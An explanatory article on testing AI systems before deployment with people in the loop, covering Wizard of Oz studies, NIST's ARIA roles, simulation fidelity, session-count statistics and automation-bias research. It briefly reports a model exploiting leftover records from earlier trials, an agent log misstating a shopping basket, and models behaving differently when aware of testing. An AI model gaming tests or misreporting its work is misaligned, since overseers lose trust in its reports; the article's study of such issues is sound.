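# Testing AI systems before deployment with people in the loop and in semi-realistic environments

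## What a pre-deployment test consists of

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI system before anyone relies on it for real work. Testers can learn a lot about a program that sorts photographs by running it on a stored set of pictures whose correct labels they already know. This method is harder to apply to conversational systems built on language models and to agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can act as well as write. These systems respond to what the person or software they are interacting with has just done, and a stored list of questions captures little of that.

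Pre-deployment tests take two broad forms. In a fully automated evaluation, programs or other models supply the inputs and score the outputs, and no person takes part in the run. In a human-in-the-loop test, people use, attack, supervise or judge the system while it runs, so their behaviour is part of the result. Automated evaluation is cheap, and a developer can repeat it after every change. But Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists false confidence as a drawback when the tasks do not match how people really use the product. Tests with people are slower and more expensive, and no two sessions are quite the same.

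The practice is older than language models. Aircraft designers connect prototype flight controls to a simulator, let test pilots fly it, and adjust how strongly the simulated aircraft responds, well before a real one flies. Around 1980, John F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to know what people would type to a calendar program that did not yet work. He sat out of sight and wrote the program's answers himself, then gradually replaced his part with code. This became known as the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain. In the version for speech interfaces, a participant talks to what seems to be a computer while a hidden operator types what they say.

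Suppose an airline wants to release an assistant that rebooks passengers after a cancellation. The assistant is a language model that can read the flight schedule and fare rules and change entries in the booking database. A passenger whose evening flight was cancelled opens a chat. She has to arrive by noon the next day, and her father, who is travelling with her, uses a wheelchair. The assistant should find a flight that suits both of them, check that the fare rules allow the change, rebook them, and tell her accurately what it has done.

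### System, surroundings, people, scorer

Any test of this assistant has four parts: the system, the environment it works in, the people who interact with it (or stand-ins for them), and a scorer.

A pre-deployment test covers both the model and the software around it. Anthropic calls this software an agent harness. It processes inputs, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The airline is therefore testing one particular model with particular instructions, tools and permissions. If it later swaps the model or lets the assistant issue refunds, it will be running a different system from the one it tested.

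Surroundings are whatever the system reads or acts on apart from people. Here they are the schedule, the database, the clock and any other program the system can reach. They can spoil a test without anyone noticing. Anthropic recommends starting every trial (one attempt at one task) from a clean state. It found that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining records left by earlier trials. In the airline's case, a trial on Monday might book the last seat on the morning flight, which would make the same task harder on Tuesday.

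A test can use real people or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play the person talking to the system under test. Anthropic notes that evaluations of conversational agents often need a second model in this role. It gives the example of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in settings such as retail support and airline booking.

The scorer is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether the system succeeded. It can check the transcript, which is the full record of the trial, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment afterwards. The two can conflict. For example, an assistant may say in its last message that a booking is confirmed when the database holds no reservation, and a scorer that reads only the conversation would pass it. Program code is fast and repeatable but rejects valid answers its author did not foresee. A model can score open-ended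 answers, but someone has to check its verdicts against those of people. Human experts are slow and expensive.

Scorers also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent reproduces published research results. A researcher then found, among other faults, a grading rule that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the benchmark repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because both changed together, nobody can tell from these two scores how much each contributed to the rise, but an outsider who saw only the 42% would have badly underestimated the agent. In a simulated booking task, the same model found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the model's answer better for the customer, but an airline might well consider it a failure.

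Passing a test once is weak evidence that an AI system is reliable, because its results vary from run to run. If an assistant succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. If three passengers bring it the same problem, there is therefore about a 58% chance that it fails to help at least one of them.

### The roles people can have

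The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a pilot that separates several human roles. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) distinguishes model testing, which confirms claimed capabilities, from red teaming, which stresses the application, and field testing, which examines how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. One of the pilot's three scenarios, Pathfinder, involves travel planning and resembles the rebooking case.

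In model testing, every application gets the same prewritten prompts. The Pathfinder prompts in the appendices to the pilot report (NIST, 2025) include a question about the best public transport from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, and a follow-up about how the answer changes if someone in the group uses a wheelchair.

Attackers, or red teamers, try to make the system fail. NIST told them to get the application to state false travel information with confidence, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. An attacker can show that a failure is possible and roughly how much effort it takes to produce, but attacks are a poor guide to how often it would happen to passengers who aren't trying to cause it.

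Field testing needs ordinary users. NIST asked its field testers to plan an upcoming trip according to their own preferences, and to continue until they felt they had the information they needed. People given such loose instructions leave out details, change their minds and stop too early, as real travelers do. NIST expects field testing to show what content people actually encounter, and how often and for whom that content is helpful or harmful. However, users may not know when the system is wrong. For example, someone unfamiliar with Baltimore's buses might accept an incorrect timetable because it looks plausible.

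Judges who read the transcripts afterwards make up for some of this. In NIST's pilot, seven annotators labeled 508 dialogues, and their labels did not always agree with the impressions of the people who had held the conversations. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one Pathfinder application scored 1.67 based on field testers' answers and 3.06 based on annotators' labels. An application in the scenario on television plots scored 5.00 with field testers and 3.58 with annotators. The two groups were answering different questions, and NIST offers these scores as examples from a pilot, so they do not show which group was right. Still, a developer's picture of the risk would have depended on which group they consulted. Judges also cannot always reach a verdict. Before calibration, annotators who had to say whether an application had broken its rules on what to share or withhold chose "unable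 to determine" in 111 of 741 cases, or 15%. Having a judge read transcripts only after the run is a borderline case of human-in-the-loop testing, because the judge affects the result but has no part in the conversation.

Two other roles, the supervisor and the hidden operator, are outside NIST's scheme. A supervisor watches the system at work and can correct or stop it. Tests with a supervisor examine how the person and the system perform together, for example whether an airline employee notices that the assistant has proposed a flight with no wheelchair space before approving it. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, and a test of the assistant alone cannot measure this. A hidden operator plays the part of the machine, as in Kelley's method. This shows what passengers would ask of an assistant that does not exist yet and how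 they would phrase it, but not what errors a real model would make.

### Which parts are real

A semi-realistic environment is a test setting in which some parts (people, data, tools, consequences) are real and others are imitations. NIST describes its field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". In those tests, the application and the people using it were real. The travel plans were partly real at best, since the instructions began with "suppose". The consequences were not real, because nobody had to take the trip.

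The military has sorted simulations in a similar way for decades. *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) traces the classification to a 1991 paper on training by General Paul Gorman. The US Department of Defense's glossary (DoD, 1998) defines the three categories by whether the people and the systems they operate are real.

| | Real systems | Simulated systems |
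|---|---|---|
| Real people | Live: a pilot flies a jet on an exercise | Virtual: a pilot flies a simulator |
| Simulated people | No official name | Constructive: a simulated pilot flies a simulated jet |

Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* adds place to the definition, so a live exercise also needs a real location. The glossary acknowledges that human participation and the realism of equipment are matters of degree, with no clear division between the categories, and that the classification leaves out "simulated people working real equipment".

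That empty box matters for AI agents, because when the rebooking assistant changes entries in the live database, a program is doing an employee's job with the employee's own tools. Holland and colleagues observe that technology has now filled the box, which some people call "autonomy". Their example is the AlphaDogfight trial, in which an AI pilot defeated an experienced human pilot, but it does not quite fit because the AI's aircraft was simulated. More usefully, they adopt a proposal from earlier work by Loper and Sitterle to count the AI as a third actor beside people and conventional systems, and always to use the real AI, because running the actual software is more practical than building a cruder copy. A pre-deployment test likewise uses the real assistant, and the testers choose how much of the world around it to imitate.

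Fidelity is how closely a given feature of a test setting matches the same feature of the place of use. A test can have high fidelity in one feature and low fidelity in another. For example, the airline could copy its database exactly but use simulated passengers who never lose patience. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's results in an imitation of a setting and its results in the real one. For simulated users, one measure of this gap is calibration error, which is calculated by grouping tasks of similar difficulty, finding the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated users and with people in each group, and averaging these differences. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also contribute to the gap if the model then behaves differently.

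### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" has other uses that are easy to confuse with testing. In the 1998 glossary, it is a synonym for an interactive model, which is one that requires human participation. The testing sense comes from this one. In discussions of safeguards, the phrase means that a person must approve a released system's actions before they take effect. In machine learning, it often means that people label examples or rank a model's answers, and developers train the model on their choices.

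One airline employee could do all three jobs in a week, playing a stranded passenger, ranking pairs of replies for the next training run, and approving real rebookings. Only playing the passenger is a test. Having her approve rebookings is a precaution, and the airline would have to test separately whether it works, with people in the supervisor's role. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is different because it need not involve a person. Engineers connect a physical component, such as a car's brake controller, to a computer model of the machine it will control.

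### From fixed questions to a supervised pilot

The airline could put its assistant through six tests on the way to release.

| Test | What happens | What becomes real |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Testers send every version the same written questions, and a program checks the answers | The assistant |
| Simulated users | A language model plays the passenger, and the assistant changes bookings in a copy of the database | The give and take of a conversation |
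| Recruited people | Volunteers play passengers with invented trips | The people |
| Replay test | The assistant receives the opening of past chats and continues them, and testers examine the continuation | The passengers' problems, in their own words |
| Silent trial (or shadow mode) | The assistant works on live cases, and the airline records its proposals without acting on them | The present: today's cancellations and today's free seats |
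| Supervised pilot | The assistant rebooks a limited number of passengers while an employee watches and can correct or stop it | The consequences |

The stages move towards real work, but not every part of the test becomes more realistic at each step. Real people react to the assistant's messages when the airline recruits volunteers, and again in the pilot. In a replay test, the passenger can't respond to the new model because she wrote her messages months ago to someone else. In a silent trial, she is talking to an employee and never sees what the assistant proposed. An assistant that words its questions confusingly could therefore do well in both, with the problem first showing up when a passenger misreads a question in the pilot.

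An error in the pilot can also do more harm than a wrong answer to a fixed question, because if the employee misses it, a man in a wheelchair can be left at the wrong airport. Developers therefore have good reason to find errors early, and to add the ones they find late to the early tests. Anthropic advises teams to begin an automated evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, so a passenger's misreading of the assistant in the pilot could become a test question for the next version.

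## How people in a test bring errors to light

People in a test bring errors to light in four ways: they supply inputs nobody had written down in advance, notice wrong outputs, act on outputs so that the consequences appear, and leave a record of corrections. For example, a passenger who misreads an airline's rebooking assistant exposes a fault that nobody on the airline's team had thought to test for. A test with dozens of people can still miss an error, either because it never came up or because everyone who saw it accepted it. Testers can roughly estimate how likely each is.

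### Four routes to an error

People don't keep to the form that developers expect when they write test questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that operates a web browser. Each participant ran three set tasks and then one of their own choosing. Even on the set tasks, participants edited the agent's plan, and some changed their request after the agent gave its final answer. The researchers had to adjust their definition of a correct result to match, which isn't possible in a test with fixed questions and answers. Users may also leave out information the model needs, as members of the public often did in a University of Oxford trial of medical chatbots.

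People can also recognise a wrong output when no answer key exists. IBM built a tool that learns from a few highlighted examples to extract similar items, such as ISO standard numbers, from documents. In *A Simulation-Based Evaluation Framework for Interactive AI Systems and Its Application*, Hanafi, Katsis and colleagues (2022) describe asking subject experts to use the tool and report unsatisfactory results. The experts found problems, but their reports were few and covered only a small part of what users might do. Like NIST's field testers, they could also report only the errors they knew enough to recognise.

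Some errors show only when somebody uses the output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a defect that made later automatic checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed those checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. A simulated setting can hide errors in the same way. For example, a volunteer planning an invented trip never reaches the gate, and so never learns that the flight has no space for a wheelchair.

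Finally, people who correct an output and carry on leave evidence even if they never complain. If an airline employee changes the assistant's proposed flight before confirming it, the log holds both versions. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar idea in its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. It asks medical device manufacturers to record repeated attempts, signs of confusion and "close calls", in which a user has difficulty or makes a mistake that could cause harm but recovers in time.

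The record of an error has to be good enough for developers to use. IBM's experts had to describe by hand the sequence of actions that led to each fault, and developers then had to rewrite that sequence as a test case before they could look for the cause. Automatic logging removes much of this work, but someone still has to interpret the log. When an employee changes a booking, the assistant may have been wrong, the employee may have been correcting her own mistake, the passenger may have changed their mind, or the employee may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

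### A hidden operator in place of the system

To run a Wizard of Oz test of its assistant, the airline would first write a few situations, such as a cancelled evening flight when the passenger has a deadline the next day. It would avoid suggesting how to phrase a request, because participants tend to reuse phrases they have just read. It would also write rules for the hidden operator, covering which records she may look up, which changes the finished assistant could make, and how she should reply to requests outside those limits.

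A participant types to what he believes is the assistant. An operator in another room reads each message, looks up the answer in a copy of the flight schedule and replies in the assistant's style, while software saves every message with a timestamp. Afterwards the team tells the participant that a person wrote the replies and asks what he expected at the points where he hesitated.

The team sorts the saved messages by what people wanted and extends the program to handle the most common requests. In the next round, with new participants, the program answers what it can and the operator answers the rest. The team measures progress by the share of messages that still need her, and uses those messages to decide what to build next. When that share is small enough, the team runs a round without her.

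The operator's main weakness as a stand-in is that she understands too much. She will know immediately that "the chair doesn't fold" is a question about cargo doors, so the conversation will go more smoothly than it would with a program. Strict rules help, but she has to follow them for hours, and fast enough that nobody suspects a person is typing.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that researchers studying web-browsing agents often relied on this method because the technology they wanted to study did not always exist. A language model can now hold the conversation, so teams have less need for a human operator to do it. Having a person imitate the machine is still useful when researchers want to see how people respond to a particular error at a particular moment, because they can't wait for a real model to make it. Several of the automation bias experiments described below do this with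 prepared advice.

### HINT: crowdworkers and a working prototype

One encounter with a system shows little about how people adapt to it. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method built at Microsoft for testing that adaptation before release. The name is short for Human-AI Integration Testing and comes from integration testing in software, where developers test components together after each has passed alone.

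The tester supplies a prototype that people can operate, a task and its data, and a sequence of sessions. Chen and colleagues used an email program with two AI features. One ranked search results, and participants had to find one message in an inbox of 80 from a description of it. The other flagged messages that mentioned a meeting or appointment, and participants had to mark every such message in an inbox of 35 to 45. The messages came from the published archive of the energy company Enron, and the researchers had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

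Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each did a training exercise, then two sessions with the AI switched off and four with it on. After every session, they answered a survey on topics including effort, confidence and trust. The prototype logged how long they worked, how many messages they opened, how much they used the AI's help, and what share of their marking actions changed an earlier mark. The tester then receives a report that shows these measures alongside the AI's accuracy when it works without people.

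The researchers controlled how good the AI was, so they could check whether the method detected a known change. In some tests they switched the AI from good to poor, or from poor to good, after the second of the four AI sessions. With the search feature, people responded to both changes. With the event detector, people responded when it got worse but not when it improved. One participant wrote, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it." An automated evaluation would have shown a clear improvement in the detector that these users never noticed.

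In another pair of tests, one version of the search feature sometimes ranked the wanted message first and sometimes about tenth, while the other steadily ranked it around third. The erratic version had the better average score. People did about equally well with both, but they had to put in substantially more effort with the erratic one.

The sessions without AI also revealed a flaw in the experiment. The group about to get a good event detector and the group about to get a poor one were supposed to be comparable, but they differed before either had used a detector. Without the baseline sessions, a tester could have attributed this existing difference to the AI.

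HINT has limits that matter for a system like the rebooking assistant. Chen and colleagues recruited 400 people across eight tests and kept data from 313, dropping those who did not finish or whose results suggested they weren't trying. That is sensible quality control, but it also excludes anyone who gives up because the prototype is maddening. Crowdworkers also can't replace experts, and the email tasks had right answers fixed in advance. Of 13 practitioners who read the reports, nine said they would use the method. One of the others objected that his team's recommendation service depends on personal context that no hired judge would have.

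### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose the assistant makes a particular error in a share *p* of sessions, and whoever is present notices it with probability *d*. The chance that one session yields a report of the error is then *pd*, and the chance that it does not is 1 − *pd*. If *n* sessions are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them yields a report is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

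For an error that occurs in 5% of sessions, the result depends heavily on *d*:

| Chance that someone notices the error (*d*) | Chance of at least one report in 15 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 59 |
| 50% | 32% | 119 |
| 20% | 14% | 299 |

Halving participants' attention roughly doubles the number of sessions needed. An airline that can't run 119 sessions might do better to raise *d* by having a trained observer check each booking against the database than to recruit more volunteers.

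A test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If an error occurs in a share *p* of sessions and testers always notice it, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence. It is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 15 sessions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20% (the exact figure is 18%), and zero in 300 sessions with a rate of up to 1%. If people notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

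These figures look discouraging beside the FDA's advice that 15 participants is a practical minimum for the final human-factors test of a medical device. The FDA relies on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use the same software and then drew samples of different sizes from the results. Samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but one sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

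The advice and the formula differ because they concern different errors. If every problem in Faulkner's software had been equally easy to find, the 86% found by five people would imply that each person had about a 32% chance of finding any given problem, and 15 people should have found 99.7%. They found 97%, as one would expect if some problems were much harder to find than others. Her percentages also cover only known problems, so they leave out any that none of the 60 people met.

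According to the FDA, formulas of this kind assume that the probability of finding a problem is fixed and the same for every participant, and that one problem doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The FDA says none of this holds in practice, and it treats the test mainly as a qualitative way to find which part of a device causes trouble and why. Fifteen people are a reasonable number for finding a confusing screen that trips up one user in three. But a language model may fail only on an unusual request or an unlucky phrasing, and 15 sessions have little better than an even chance of revealing such an error, even if everyone is alert.

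The sessions may also not be independent. Fifteen volunteers from the same office may phrase things alike and overlook the same things, and 15 sessions with one person reveal less than one session each with 15 people. In both cases the formula overstates what the test will find. Testers can offset this by choosing sessions in which they expect trouble, such as those with wheelchair users who have tight connections. That raises *p* within the test, but the share of failures then doesn't directly measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

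### Estimating what everyone missed

The formula needs values for *p* and *d*, which a tester rarely knows. Two old techniques estimate the number of undiscovered errors from the test results.

One method is to plant errors. The airline could alter 20 of the assistant's stored replies so that each contains a mistake, mix them with unaltered replies, and give the set to employees for review. Suppose the employees find 12 of the 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with 30 natural ones. If they caught natural errors at the same rate, there were 50 natural errors in total, and 20 remain.

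The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. People tend to plant errors that are too obvious, such as an arrival before the departure, while a language model's own mistakes often read smoothly. Reviewers then appear to catch a larger share of the natural errors than they do, and the estimate comes out too low. If they really catch only 40% of natural errors, the 30 they found imply a total of 75. If the planted errors are harder to find than the natural ones, the estimate comes out too high. Chance also matters with numbers this small. Finding 12 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which puts the total between 37 and 83.

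In the other technique, which needs no planted errors, two groups search the same material independently and the tester compares their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one group finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the errors the first group found. If it also found half of all the errors, there are 30 in total. The two groups together found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so 5 remain undiscovered.

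This estimate is usually too low. Both groups tend to find the easy errors and miss the subtle ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and a large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. The estimate is also too low when the groups talk to each other or have had the same training. It is too high when the groups divide the work, for example with one concentrating on refunds and the other on wheelchairs, or when they describe one error so differently that the tester counts it as two. If the overlap were 8 instead of 10, the estimated total would rise from 30 to about 38.

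Neither technique can count errors that the kind of people recruited could not recognise. For example, two groups of volunteers who know nothing about fare rules will agree closely with each other but miss every mistake about fares.

### How often people miss AI errors

Planted errors also allow an experimenter to measure *d* directly, because the experimenter knows when the advice was wrong. Most research on automation bias works this way. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) surveys earlier work and explains that the bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An airline employee makes an error of commission if she approves a wrong flight that the assistant suggested, and an error of omission if the assistant doesn't mention a missing visa and she doesn't think of it either.

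Some of the highest rates come from an earlier study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The study probably exaggerates the danger in that no hospital would knowingly buy a system that is wrong on 12 of 40 images. But it may also understate the danger, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to stay watchful.

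Newer experiments use real language models, or advice that looks like theirs. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, and for the rest the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and in 76.1% in the other group. These figures cover all six cases, so if performance did not change on the three with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

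Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested members of the public with short reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, hidden instructions made a chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* gives the acceptance rate for faulty answers as 79.8%, a figure that comes from one experiment with 359 people and counts only problems on which they had used the chatbot. The same people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time, so they did distinguish between good and bad answers, but only a little.

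Other results look far milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that when medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, where this kind of automation bias could not occur.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, then gave a final answer. Physicians who had been right gave up the right answer in about 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Across all 736 decisions, right answers turned into wrong ones only 23 times, or 3%. A tester who wants a value for *d* needs a rate among cases where the AI was wrong.

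These experiments mostly concern single answers, but a person working with an agent has a long series of actions to check. In the browser study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the person and the agent together ended with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket in the browser held two.

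If testers of the rebooking assistant overruled its mistakes as rarely as Shaw and Nave's participants did, *d* would be about 0.2, and the team would need roughly 300 sessions for a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs in 5% of them. The actual *d* could be higher, because Shaw and Nave's problems were chosen for their tempting wrong answers and a passenger who wants to get home has more at stake than a study participant. But a team that assumes *d* = 1 will nearly always overestimate its chance of finding errors.

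### What raises detection

The radiologists' results show that experience protects people only partly. All the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on the abilities and failings of language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. A large effect remained despite the course, but the trial can't show how much the course helped because it had no untrained group.

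Warning people that an AI can make errors may help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that was wrong on one type of pattern. On that type, people using the AI made errors about a third of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone, and the warning made hardly any difference. In the second phase, people who had been warned made errors on 15% of those patterns, compared with 24% for people who had not.

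The evidence on time is mixed. Time pressure did not change how often the tumour-cell experts gave in to wrong advice, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, time limits lowered accuracy overall. These results don't prove that extra time alone would make people check, and the effort of checking and the reward for it seem to matter at least as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken label when doing so took more work. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, as PsyPost reports, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Testers can pay a bonus for found errors, but immediate feedback is harder to provide because someone must already know the right answer.

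Showing people the evidence behind an AI's answer can make them less likely to catch its errors. In the dermatology study, physicians who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgements determined which group a case fell into, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But more physicians also accepted correct advice when the citations seemed to support it (77% against 34%), which suggests that they treated the citations as a sign of quality whether or not that sign was accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

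Evidence seems to help when checking it takes less work than solving the problem again. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that supports this, and the browser study is consistent with it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and many who accepted a wrong answer said the process had looked reasonable. They found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements. The researchers then built an interface that listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. Anyone relying on participants' confidence ratings would have judged the new interface a success.

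Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's also reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. But the dermatologists worked in that order and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The extra time this takes defeats much of the purpose of an assistant in daily use, though it may be acceptable to a tester.

Another approach is to have other models criticise the answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, both based on the average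 verdict of three models from other families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings. Unlike a rating, a written critique could name the suspected mistake, so the physician would know where to look. Both ratings and critiques depend on the other models not making the same mistake as the first, because a green light on a wrong answer gives people another reason to accept it.

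## Controlled studies in which people use the system

A controlled study can compare results on the same tasks from people with the system, people without it, and the system working alone. The comparison can show whether people do better with the system than without it, and how much of a failure came from the model and how much from the conversation. A team that only watches people use its prototype will learn some of the ways it fails, but can't determine either of these.

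### What the comparisons isolate

Suppose the airline writes ten travel problems and has experienced staff agree on the correct solution to each. It randomly assigns volunteers to use either the rebooking assistant or the existing website and phone line. It also gives the assistant the full text of each problem with no volunteer involved. Say the assistant alone solves 90% of the problems, people using it solve 60%, and people without it solve 50%. The assistant then raises people's success rate by 10 percentage points, but they still score 30 points below the assistant alone. That gap is a reason to improve how the assistant asks questions and explains its answers before paying for a more knowledgeable model.

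Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the tool they use, including traits nobody thought to measure. If volunteers could choose, keen chatbot users would pick the assistant, and researchers would mistake their skill for an effect of the assistant. Chance can still leave the groups unequal, especially if they are small. Measuring participants before anyone uses the system, as in the baseline sessions of Microsoft's HINT tests, can reveal this.

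The control group should have whatever people would use if the system didn't exist, because comparing against people with no help makes the system look more useful than it is. The run without people should use the same tasks and scorer, since otherwise a difference in scores could just mean that one set of tasks was harder. Many researchers also preregister a trial by publishing the main measure and planned analysis in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

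### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues used this design to find out whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Every scenario contained irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each description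 could fit, and their combined lists became the answer key.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Participants said which level of care they needed and named the conditions they had considered. The answer about conditions counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and collected 600 responses from each.

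| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

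On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using them did worse on both measures, although for Llama 3 the difference in choosing the level of care could have been due to chance.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be. The trial found no significant difference between the control group and the users of any model in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

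### Where the right answers got lost

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

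The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the most serious example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Their messages were very similar, but only the first participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would be expected to ask about that, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

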